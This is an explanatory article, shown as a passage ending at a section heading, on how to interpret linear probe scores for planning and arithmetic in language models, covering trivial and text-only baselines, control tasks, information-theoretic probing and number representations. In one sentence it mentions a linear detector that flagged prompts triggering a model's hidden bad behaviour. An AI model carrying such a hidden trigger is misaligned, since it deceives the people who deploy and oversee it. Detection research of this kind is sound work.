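# Interpreting linear probe results for planning and numerical computation in language models: baselines and controls

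## What a linear probe is and how its scores are computed

A linear probe is a simple statistical model, usually a logistic or linear regression, that researchers train to predict a quantity from the internal state of a neural network. For example, a probe might predict the result of an addition from the state of a language model partway through the calculation, or the last word of a line of verse from the state of a model about to write that line. When the probe predicts the quantity well on examples it was not trained on, researchers conclude that the internal state carries information about the quantity. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced probes for image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, and compared them to thermometers that measure a network's temperature at many points at once. Belinkov's (2021) critical review of the method, *Probing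 Classifiers*, traces the idea to work from a year earlier that fitted classifiers to word vectors.

Plans and calculations are natural things to probe for because a model's output often doesn't show them. A language model writes its text piece by piece, so while it writes the first word, a plan for the tenth, if there is one, exists only inside the model. When a model answers a sum without showing its working, the carry also exists only inside the model. Behavioural tests can show that a line rhymes or that a sum is right, but they can hardly show when the model settled on the rhyme or how it reached the sum. Safety researchers also have reason to look for intents that do not show in the output, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying model internals, lists among the reasons to look inside a model. Probing takes few resources,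 and a probe's score often becomes the main evidence.

### From tokens to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. GPT-3, for instance, splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics" (Millière, 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). The model looks up a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, for each token, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers.

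A layer does two things to the vector at each position. Its attention module gathers information from the vectors at that position and earlier ones, giving some of them more weight than others. Then a small feed-forward network, the MLP, transforms the result at each position separately. Both modules add their output to what was already there. Leaving out a rescaling step, layer $\ell$ computes

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

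where $h_0$ stands for the token vectors at the start. The vector at one layer for one token position is an *activation*, or hidden state. In Meta's Llama-2 models an activation has 4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter version and 8,192 in the 70-billion one. The smaller model has 32 layers, so a ten-token prompt produces 320 activations on top of the ten starting vectors, and a researcher could fit a separate probe at any layer and position.

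After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program that runs the model picks one token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so its activations don't depend on later tokens. The end of the prompt is a sensible place to look for a plan because no word of the response exists yet, so a probe cannot succeed there by reading the response itself.

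A linear probe can succeed by picking up information that was already in the prompt. An activation is a fixed function of the input, so it cannot hold more information about a quantity than the input does, and each further layer can only preserve or lose that information. But layers can change its form. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the image file's raw bytes. The printout holds at least as much information, but only the photograph would let a person recognize the danger in time to run. Similarly, layers can turn a quantity that would take a lot of work to get from the raw text into one that a weighted sum of activations can recover. A linear probe tests whether a weighted sum can recover the quantity.

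### Training the probe

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used the standard method to test whether Llama-2 models encode the latitude and longitude of places. They ran 39,585 place names through each model and saved the activation at the last token of each name, at every layer. The model's weights stayed frozen, since probing doesn't change the model. For each layer, this gave a table with one row per place and one column per number in the activation. They fitted a regression to predict the coordinates from the rows for some of the places, and scored it on the rest.

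The only extra difficulty in probing for plans and calculations is obtaining the labels. To probe for a plan, a researcher lets the model finish its response, notes the property of interest, such as the last word or the length, and uses it to label an activation from before the response began. For arithmetic, the label can be either the true result or the number the model wrote. These differ wherever the model makes mistakes, so the choice of label determines whether the probe tests for the correct result or for the model's own answer.

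When the label is a yes or no, the usual choice is logistic regression. For an activation $h$ the probe outputs a probability

$$p = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

with one weight in $w$ for each number in the activation and a single offset $b$. Fitting means choosing $w$ and $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy over the training examples,

$$-\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i) \,\big],$$

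a penalty that grows steeply when the probe puts high probability on the wrong label. For more than two labels the probe has one set of weights per label, and a softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The problem is convex, as Alain and Bengio point out, so the fitting procedure cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

When the label is a number, most studies use ridge regression. Stack the activations into a matrix $A$ with $n$ rows, and the targets into $Y$. The probe is then

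$$\hat W = \arg\min_W \; \|Y - AW\|^2 + \lambda \|W\|^2 = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1} A^\top Y .$$

The first term is the squared error. The second makes large weights costly, and $\lambda$ sets how costly. The penalty matters because activations are so wide. With 4,096 columns and only 2,000 training rows, plain least squares can typically match every training target exactly, including targets that someone drew at random, so a score on the training data is worthless. (How much a probe can learn on its own account even with these precautions is the question that control tasks, the same task with random labels, address.)

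Probes should therefore be scored on held-out data, and both $\lambda$ and the layer should be chosen without using that data. Gurnee and Tegmark tuned $\lambda$ by cross-validation within the training set. If a researcher tries 32 layers and reports the best test score, that score will tend to be too high because it is the largest of 32 noisy numbers. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, reran these probes on Llama-2 and a smaller model, Pythia, and chose the layer by validation within the training set.

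A probe's score also depends on how much the test items differ from the training items. A random split can put one Bavarian town in the training set and its neighbour in the test set. When Gurnee and Tegmark withheld whole countries from training instead, the average error for the largest model rose from 0.071 to 0.164, still far below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Probes on generated text have the same problem when prompts share a template or when positions from a single response fall on both sides of the split.

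### Scores and the guesses they have to beat

Belinkov gives the example of a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low, which can't be answered without something to compare it with. The lowest baseline is the *trivial predictor*, which ignores the activations and always makes the same guess, chosen to score as well as possible. The best guess depends on the metric. According to *Metrics and scoring*, a manual page for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, it is the most common label for accuracy, the mean for squared error, and the median for absolute error.

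| Metric | What it measures | Trivial predictor | What that predictor scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of items that get the right label | The most common label | That label's share of the items |
| Balanced accuracy | Accuracy within each class, averaged over the classes | Any one label | 1 divided by the number of classes |
| AUC | Probability that a random positive item scores above a random negative one | The same score for every item | 0.5 |
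| R² | Share of the target's variance that the predictions account for | The mean | 0 |
| Mean absolute error | Average distance between prediction and target | The median | Depends on the data, in the target's own units |

For numerical targets the formulas are

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}, \qquad \mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |y_i - \hat y_i| ,$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the prediction for item $i$ and $\bar y$ the mean of the targets. R² cannot exceed 1, but nothing stops it from going below 0 on held-out data: a probe that predicts worse than the mean gets a negative score. Because it squares the errors, it also behaves oddly on quantities that span many sizes, where a few huge values can decide the result.

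A probe's mean absolute error should be compared with the error from always guessing the median, because the median is the constant guess that minimizes this error. For example, five responses of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 900 tokens have a mean of 200 and a median of 30. Always guessing the mean gives an average error of 280 tokens, while always guessing the median gives 182. A probe with an average error of 200 tokens would therefore look useful compared with the mean, but it would be less accurate than always guessing the median.

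### Ninety percent for saying nothing

Accuracy misleads most when one label is much more common than the other, which is the usual situation when the label is whether a capable model got something right. Say a researcher trains a probe to tell, from activations, whether the model's answer to a problem will be wrong. Of 1,000 test items, 900 answers are correct and 100 are wrong. The probe flags 60 items as wrong:

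| | Probe flags it | Probe lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| 100 wrong answers | 40 | 60 |
| 900 correct answers | 20 | 880 |

The probe is right on 40 + 880 items, an accuracy of 92%. That sounds like a good detector until one notices that it misses most of what it is there to detect. Always saying "correct" scores 90%, which is the *majority baseline* here, and the probe improves on it by two points. Balanced accuracy makes the weakness plain:

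$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac{40}{100} + \tfrac{880}{900}\right) \approx 0.69,$$

against 0.50 for always saying "correct".

Both numbers depend on where the probe draws the line. A logistic probe outputs a probability, and someone has to decide how high it must be before the item counts as flagged. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does away with that decision. It goes through all 100 × 900 pairs of a wrong and a correct answer and counts how often the wrong one has the higher score, with ties counting half:

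$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i \in +}\sum_{j \in -}\Big(\mathbb 1[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac12 \mathbb 1[s_i = s_j]\Big).$$

Here $s$ is the probe's score, and the wrong answers are the positive class. The AUC can vary widely even when the counts in the table, and so the 92% and the 69%, stay the same. Suppose the 60 wrong answers below the threshold all score just under it, higher than the 880 correct answers that are also below it. Then the AUC is at least 0.97, and the probe is excellent but its threshold is too high. If those 60 instead score lower than all 880, the AUC is at most 0.40, which is worse than chance.

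A common remedy is to train the probe on equal numbers of both classes. The retrained probe typically flags more items, but this doesn't settle which mix of classes the score should refer to. If the retrained probe flags 70 of the 100 wrong answers and 200 of the 900 correct ones, its balanced accuracy rises to 74%, but its accuracy drops to 77%, 13 points below the majority baseline. *TRIAGE*, a set of guidelines for reporting on clinical AI models, warns that such rebalancing does not in general protect against optimistic estimates of accuracy, and recommends balanced accuracy as an alternative.

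Balancing the test set as well changes the scores even though the probe stays the same. On 500 wrong and 500 correct answers, the original probe, flagging at the same rates as before, would flag 200 of the wrong ones and about 11 of the correct ones. Its accuracy would fall from 92% on the natural mix to 69%, while the share of its flags that are right would rise from 67% (40 of 60) to 95%. Balanced accuracy or AUC is better for comparing layers or models, since neither shifts merely because the class mix does. Anyone using the probe as an alarm needs to know how many false alarms it raises on the natural mix. In both cases, accuracy is nearly impossible to interpret without the class mix of the test set.

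### Decodable, computed, used

A constant guess ignores the item, so beating it means little when the prompt's words reveal a lot about the quantity. A *text-only baseline* is a stricter comparison. It predicts the quantity from the prompt's words or simple features of them, without any activations of the model under study. Such baselines are strong for Gurnee and Tegmark's world map. Barenholtz averaged ready-made word vectors, which are the same for a given word in every context, and reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, reached 0.61 by counting short runs of letters in the place names.

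Garg suggests reading a score as the fraction it covers of the distance between such a floor and a ceiling, the best that anyone could do from the full input:

$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}{R^2_{\text{ceiling}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}} .$$

The probe on the largest Llama-2 model had an R² of 0.91 for places around the world. The true ceiling is unknown, but if it is set to 1, that score is 77% of the way from the floor to the ceiling. For places within New York City, the same model's probe scored 0.36 against a floor of 0.33, which is only about 4% of the way. The smallest model's probe scored 0.22, below the floor. The raw scores show that the largest model's probe did worse on New York than on the world, but they don't show that the place names alone account for nearly all of its New York score.

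A score well above a text-only baseline can support quite different claims, and papers do not always state which one they mean. The weakest claim is that the information is *decodable*, meaning that a probe can predict it from activations, on held-out data, better than a stated baseline. Decodability is enough for an alarm, such as a linear detector described by Barez and colleagues that identified the prompts that triggered a model's hidden bad behaviour with an AUC above 0.99. A low score from a linear probe does not show that the information is missing, because the model may encode it in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

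The claim that the model *computed* the quantity is stronger. It means that the model's own processing produced the quantity and represented it in the activations, and that the probe did not assemble it from simpler ingredients. Gurnee and Tegmark give a counterexample in which a model encodes only the country of each place. A regression could then learn a latitude for every country and produce a passable map, even though the model had no such map.

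The claim that a model *uses* information is causal. It means that changing the information inside the model changes the output in the predicted way. Information can be *decodable* on trials where the model doesn't use it, as in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), where a linear probe recovered the correct answer 74% of the time, 37 times the chance rate, from activations of runs in which the model had answered incorrectly. A probe's held-out score can't show whether the model uses what the probe finds. Testing that requires an intervention such as activation patching, in which the researcher replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding one from another and measures what happens to the output.

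## Part-of-speech tags and random labels

Many early probes of language models tested for grammatical information. The standard task was part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe uses the activation for one word in a sentence to predict whether the word is a singular noun, a past-tense verb, an adjective and so on. By 2019 such probes could score about 97%, but it was unclear how much of that score was due to the model, because a probe trained on a million labelled words could easily learn for itself that "of" is a preposition. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed training the probe a second time, on random labels, to measure how much it can learn on its own.

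They studied ELMo, a 2018 language model. ELMo computes a vector for each word from its spelling, then runs two recurrent layers over the sentence to mix in information from the surrounding words. They trained the probe on about 950,000 words from the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text in which annotators labeled each word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags.

To build the control task, Hewitt and Liang drew one random tag for each distinct word in the vocabulary and gave it to every occurrence of that word. If "dog" was assigned the tag for past-tense verbs, it kept that tag throughout the training and held-out text. They drew common tags more often than rare ones, so the mix of labels stayed about the same. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, since they didn't exist when it was trained. The probe can get them right only by recognising the word from its activation and recalling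 the tag that went with it in training. It has to guess the tags of words not seen in training, which limits its score.

*Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones. These are the results for ELMo's first layer:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
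| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

A hidden layer lets the probe combine its inputs nonlinearly before the final weighted sum. It adds 0.1 points of accuracy on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones, so the gain on real tags could easily come from memorizing words better. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely lowers accuracy on the real tags but lowers it by 12 points on the random ones. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the probe during training, was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it lowered selectivity from 4.5 to 4.1.

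The linear probe's 71.2% accuracy on random labels shows how well it can do on these activations when it can succeed only by recognising words. It doesn't show how the probe reaches 97.2% on real tags, so the 71.2 isn't the part of that score that the probe memorised.

### How a weighted sum can memorise

It may seem odd that a linear probe can learn random tags at all. Part of the explanation is a counting result that Thomas Cover published in 1965, which Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives in a page. Take $p$ points in $N$ dimensions, in general position, meaning that any $N$ or fewer of them are linearly independent. There are $2^p$ ways to divide them into two classes. The number of divisions that a flat boundary through the origin can separate is

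$$C(p,N) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\binom{p-1}{i}.$$

The proof adds one point at a time. Each separable division of the existing points stays separable with the new point on at least one side. If some separating boundary passes through the new point, the division produces two separable divisions, because shifting the boundary slightly can put the point on either side. Requiring the boundary to pass through a given point removes one dimension, so $C(p+1,N) = C(p,N) + C(p,N-1)$. Applying this step repeatedly gives the formula.

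If there are no more points than dimensions, the sum comes to $2^p$, so a linear boundary can separate the points under *any* labelling. With twice as many points as dimensions, it can separate exactly half of the labellings, and for large $N$ the share quickly falls to almost zero as more points are added. The offset $b$ in a probe acts as one extra dimension, so four points in a plane count as $p=4$, $N=3$, and a line can separate 14 of the 16 labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two labellings it cannot separate are those that give diagonally opposite corners the same label and adjacent corners different labels. With activations of 4,096 numbers, a linear probe can fit any yes-or-no labels on up to 4,097 examples in general position, though real activations are often too structured to meet this condition.

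Held-out testing detects this kind of memorisation. When each example has its own random label, the weights that fit the training examples don't help on new ones, and accuracy falls to chance. Hewitt and Liang assigned their random labels to words instead. Most of the words in the held-out sentences also appear in the training set, so the probe can still use what it memorised about them. Held-out testing misses any shortcut that the training and test sets share, such as a word, a prompt template or a position in the text.

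The Penn Treebank has far more distinct words than an ELMo activation has dimensions (1,024), so Cover's result doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can learn every random tag, and the probe didn't learn them all. But a few hundred common words make up a large share of English text, so a probe can score well by learning only their tags. This probably accounts for much of the probe's score of 71.2.

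### Two layers and a model with random weights

Several earlier studies had found that probes tag words more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, which suggested that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang ran the linear probe with both sets of tags on both layers. They also ran it on an untrained version, which kept ELMo's trained spelling-based word vectors but passed them through a recurrent network with random weights:

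| Activations | Real tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Random recurrent network | 96.3 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 |

A probe on the second layer is 0.6 points less accurate than one on the first, but 5.4 points more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes use word identity as a clue to the tag, and that word identity is easier to recover from the first layer because that layer is closer to the word vectors. If they are right, the first layer's slightly higher accuracy has little to do with grammar.

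The top row is an *untrained-model baseline*, the same probe on the same architecture with random weights. ELMo's second layer beats it by just 0.3 points, which on its own would suggest that the layer learned almost nothing about parts of speech from training. Random weights scramble the input but mostly keep different words apart, so a probe with enough labels can learn the task from the scrambled input. The baseline therefore tests whether the input, the architecture and the probe's training would have produced the score even if the model had learned nothing.

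The accuracy of an untrained baseline depends heavily on how much of the model is random. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) randomized all of GPT-2's weights, including its word vectors. The tagging accuracy of a logistic regression fell from 89.6% to 38.8%, compared with a majority baseline of 12.6%. A study that reports an untrained baseline should state which parts of the model it left trained.

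Random networks are surprisingly capable at arithmetic, but hard to interpret. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze the random internal layers of small transformers and trained only the input vectors and the output layer. These networks reached 100% accuracy on ten-digit addition and on addition modulo 199, where the sum wraps around to zero at 199. The random layers could therefore already add, provided that training found the right way to encode the numbers.

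A probe cannot change how the input numbers are encoded. The closest match in these experiments is the one where Zhong and Andreas trained only the output layer, a linear map from the final activations to the answer. On addition modulo 199, it got 47.9% of the training sums right but only 0.4% of the test sums, about the rate of random guessing. The held-out test thus revealed memorisation of the kind that Cover's result allows. Accuracy was only 27.3% on ten-digit addition, but 92.3% on checking whether parentheses balance.

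An untrained baseline is therefore likely to be weak when the target is a sum. Beating it shows that training mattered, but not whether the trained model computed the sum or just encoded the two inputs in a form that lets the probe add them.

More recent models give similarly low scores with random weights. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) look for single dimensions whose sign separates the words for a concept, such as animals or emotions, from the rest of the vocabulary. In trained versions of Qwen 3.5-4B, Gemma 3-4B and Mistral 7B, nearly all of about 175 concepts passed their threshold. With random weights, the counts were 0, 0 and 11, though the average scores were still 0.60 to 0.68, above the 0.5 one might expect. Nalagatla and colleagues attribute this to similarities between word vectors that survive the random layers. Picking the best of several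 thousand dimensions may also contribute, since it raises the score even for arbitrary sets of words.

### Does the question make sense?

Hewitt and Liang had asked whether a high score means that the representation encodes linguistic structure or that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, replied that the two are the same thing. Their argument rests on the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Let $S$ be a sentence, $R$ the activations that a model computes from it, and $T$ the tag of some word in it. The mutual information

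$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

is the number of bits by which knowing $R$ reduces the uncertainty about $T$. Since $R$ is a function of $S$, the inequality gives

$$I(T;R) \le I(T;S).$$

Layers can't add information about a sentence's tags, and Pimentel and colleagues go further by arguing that layers don't lose any in principle. Activations are vectors of real numbers, so two different sentences will almost never produce exactly the same ones. In principle, one could then recover the sentence from its activations, so every layer would contain all the information about tags that the sentence contains. A perfect probe would get the same score on every layer, and that score would depend only on how well English sentences determine their tags.

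It also follows that simple probes have no special merit. If $H_q(T \mid R)$ is a probe's cross-entropy, then $H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$ can't exceed the true mutual information between $T$ and $R$, and a probe with lower cross-entropy gets closer to it. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex.

Pimentel and colleagues trained flexible probes in eleven languages on BERT, a language model, and on fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context. In theory, BERT's activations hold at least as much information about a tag as the word alone. But in six of the languages, the estimate was lower for BERT than for fastText. The largest gap was in Turkish, at 4.2% of the total uncertainty about the tag. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the lower estimates to the difficulty of learning from a limited dataset. Their probes therefore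 measured both how much information there is and how easily it can be extracted, and they call for a proper definition of this ease of extraction.

For calculations, researchers mostly want to know how easily the answer can be extracted. The text "37 × 48 =" already determines the answer, 1,776, and so do the activations at every layer. But some layer may also hold 1,776 in a form that later layers can use without repeating the multiplication, and the data-processing inequality cannot be used to determine whether one does.

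Pimentel and colleagues also object to the random labels. Real tags depend on context, so "love" can be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another. In the control task each word has a single tag, so the best possible solution is a lookup table with no learned weights. Preferring selective probes therefore means preferring probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising facts about words is part of knowing a language. This is a fair criticism of using selectivity to choose a probe, as Hewitt and Liang recommended, but a weaker criticism of reporting the control score next to the real one. To find out whether a model plans or adds, a researcher has to rule out a lookup table over features of the prompt, and the control task measures how well such a table would do.

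Li and colleagues found a different problem. They compared two ordinary probes with a third that trains no classifier. It learns a series of vectors to put in front of the input, a prefix, which gets GPT-2 itself to output the tag:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity | Real tags, untrained GPT-2 | Random tags, untrained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned prefix | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
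| Two-layer network | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Logistic regression | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

The prefix is the worst of the three by selectivity but the best by the untrained-model test, because it barely beats the majority baseline with a random GPT-2 and so seems to learn very little on its own. The two tests conflict because the control score partly measures how easy words are to tell apart, which training improves. If accuracy on the random tags depended only on the probe, it would be the same for any activations, but the last column shows that all three scores drop when GPT-2 is untrained.

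Both tests show that logistic regression learns less on its own than the two-layer network, although the comparison is imperfect because the network used all layers and the regression only the last. The tests disagree only about the prefix, which works through the model's layers instead of on their output. Selectivity remains a reasonable way to compare linear probes on the same activations of a frozen model. Using it to compare layers or models is riskier, because a layer that encoded word identity less clearly would gain selectivity without representing grammar any better. This could fully explain the gain in selectivity at ELMo's second layer.

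### Measuring how easily the information comes out

Two definitions of ease of extraction appeared in 2020. Xu and colleagues defined *usable information*, which counts only what a given family of predictors can exploit. For a family $\mathcal V$, such as all linear probes, it is

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal V}(T) - H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid R),$$

where $H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid R)$ is the lowest expected cross-entropy that any member of the family can reach from $R$, and $H_{\mathcal V}(T)$ is the lowest it can reach without any input. If the family contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. If it contains only linear probes, a layer can *increase* the usable information, because it can turn "37 × 48" into something from which a weighted sum gives 1,776. To estimate it for a linear probe, one measures how far the held-out cross-entropy falls below that of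 a predictor that knows only how common each label is.

The second definition also counts the effort of learning. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine a sender transmitting all the labels to a receiver who has only the activations. The better a probe predicts the labels, the fewer bits the sender needs to transmit them. But the receiver doesn't have the probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to communicate it.

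In the *online* version, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first $t_1$ labels go out in a plain code, which costs $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, use it to encode the next block, and train again on the larger set. The total is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_i(y_j \mid h_j)},$$

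where $h_j$ is the activation for item $j$, $y_j$ its label, $q_i$ the probability that the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels gives to that label, and $t_S$ the size of the dataset.

Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels, and a probe needs 100 of them before it gives every true label a probability of 0.9. The first 100 labels take one bit each to encode and the other 900 take about 0.15 bits each, roughly 237 bits in total. For a probe that needs 800 labels to get equally good, the total is about 830 bits. Both probes reach the same final accuracy, but the first found a pattern that was much easier to learn.

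Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers:

| ELMo activations | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags (kilobits) | Code length, random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

A plain code for all the tags would take about 5,100 kilobits. In the top row, the probe does better on the random tags than on the real ones, so its selectivity is negative. This makes sense because the random tags depend only on the word, while the real ones also depend on context, which these vectors lack. Yet the real tags need far fewer bits. Many of them follow patterns shared across words, such as endings, which a probe can learn from few examples, while it has to learn the random tags word by word. A second method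 of computing the code length, which directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, gave the same ranking.

By this measure the first layer is ahead again, with 96 kilobits against 115 for the second. The second layer was more selective because word identity was harder to recover from it, which its figure of 717 kilobits for the random tags confirms. The real tags were no easier to extract than from the first layer.

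### Controls for numbers and for positions

Selectivity is a difference between two accuracies, so a probe that predicts a number needs something else. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, trained probes to predict the coordinates and populations of cities and countries. They then shuffled the targets, retrained the probes, and reported the *probe error reduction*:

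$$\mathrm{PER} = 1 - \frac{\text{error on the real targets}}{\text{error on the shuffled targets}} .$$

They repeated the shuffle ten times and averaged the control error. A linear probe on BERT-large scored 0.555 on city coordinates, so its average error in kilometres was a little under half the control's.

A ratio can also rise because the control gets worse. When linear probes predicted the populations of countries, GPT-2 had the best error reduction of any model, 0.372, although its actual error was the largest. Its probe on shuffled targets had done unusually badly.

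Free shuffling is also a weak control. It ties the random targets to single examples, as in Cover's setting, so nothing the control probe memorises helps on held-out items, and the best it can do is predict the mean. If it does that, and the error is squared, the real probe's proportional reduction in error relative to the control equals its R². If the control probe overfits, its error is larger, and the comparison makes the real probe look better than its R² does. Shuffled targets, which studies of response length also use, can expose a leak between training and test data, but they can't measure how well the probe could do by relying on a recurring feature of the prompt.

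A stronger control starts from a guess about which feature that might be. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had reason to suspect token position. They saved the activation at every token of a model's chain of thought, then patched each activation into a second run in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled an activation *recovering* if the answer was correct. On average, 17% of the activations were recovering in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B. Linear probes predicted this label well on questions held out from training. But activations from early in the chain recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe might predict the label just by estimating the token's position.

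Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls around position. The first gives all activations at the same position one random label, much as Hewitt and Liang gave each word one random tag, and keeps the overall share of recovering labels the same. The second shuffles the real labels among the activations at each position, so every position keeps its true success rate but the link to particular questions is gone. The table gives the average AUC over 25 reasoning tasks:

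| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The selectivities are 0.221 and 0.197 against the first control, and 0.284 and 0.263 against the second. The first control shows how well the probe could do if position decided everything. The second shows that position helps very little given its actual relation to success, so it can't explain most of the real score.

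Averages can hide individual failures. On a task about judging causes, Qwen's probe had an AUC of 0.524, with selectivities of −0.021 against the first control and 0.042 against the second. All 50 probes had positive selectivity against the second control, but this probe's AUC varied by about 0.05 between data folds, so a selectivity of 0.042 is no evidence that it detected a signal.

Both controls also fail to account for differences between questions. For easy questions, many of the activations in the chain recover the answer. A probe that recognised easy questions would therefore outperform both controls, even if it couldn't distinguish between activations from the same chain. Shuffling the real labels within each question would test for this, because it keeps each question's success rate the same.

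## The size of a written number

A language model receives a number as a string of digits, and regression probes can test whether it represents the number's size. These probes often reach an R² above 0.99, but much of that score comes from how widely the test numbers are spread, which does not depend on the model.

### Lines, digits and helices

In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) gave Llama-2 and Mistral models addition problems with numbers of 2 to 10 digits. They trained ridge regressions to predict the logarithm of a number from the activation at its last digit. R² was very high at every layer, but fewer than half of the predictions came within 1% of the true number.

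Zhu and colleagues also found that the model didn't use everything the probe could decode. At the "3" in 1234, a probe can decode the value so far, 123. When they replaced the activation there with the one from the same position in 9999, the model's answer changed as if the number had become 1294. The patch transferred only the digit 9, not the value 999.

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) asked Llama 3 8B to compare numbers that differ in one digit. The model was wrong 8% of the time when the hundreds digit differed and 6% when the units digit differed, although a difference in the hundreds is much larger. Levy and Geva then trained a separate probe for each digit, which maps the activation to one of ten points on a circle. On held-out numbers up to 2,000, these probes got every digit right 91% of the time for Llama and 92% for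 Mistral 7B. A single circle with 2,000 points, one per number, gave the right number less than 1% of the time. This comparison is partly unfair, because the large circle needs an angle correct to within 0.09 degrees, while the digit circle allows an error of up to 18 degrees. The better evidence for base 10 is that the same kind of probe rarely exceeded 20% accuracy in other bases.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined a line with circles. They modelled the activation for a number $a$ as a fixed matrix times

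$$B(a) = \Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots\Big], \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100,$$

which traces a generalised helix. They tested the fit by patching it into GPT-J in place of the real activation. Patching the real activation raised the model's raw score for the right sum by 8.34. The helix raised it by 7.21, and a polynomial with the same number of terms by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the result doesn't come from the flexibility of the formula.

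The helix may not describe newer models as well. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas et al., 2026) looked for directions in the activations that control the answer to a sum. The 11 most periodic of these directions accounted for 84% of the effect in Llama 3.1 8B but only 23% in Gemma4-12B. Periodic patterns are also weak evidence on their own. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou et al., 2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every model it examined, and even in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text. An older type of recurrent network had a stronger peak at period 10 than a transformer trained on the same text, but linear probes could recover the last digit only from the transformer.

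An activation has thousands of dimensions, so it can represent a number as a point on a line, as a set of digits and as a point on a helix at the same time. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) measured the distances between activations for 26 numbers. Differences in the logarithm explained 55–63% of the variation in these distances, and differences in digit count explained 8–15%. But periodic features work better for recovering exact values. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik et al., 2025) used a probe based on sines and cosines to recover numbers from 0 to 999 almost perfectly from most models' input vectors. Linear probes did much worse.

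### One regression for two notations

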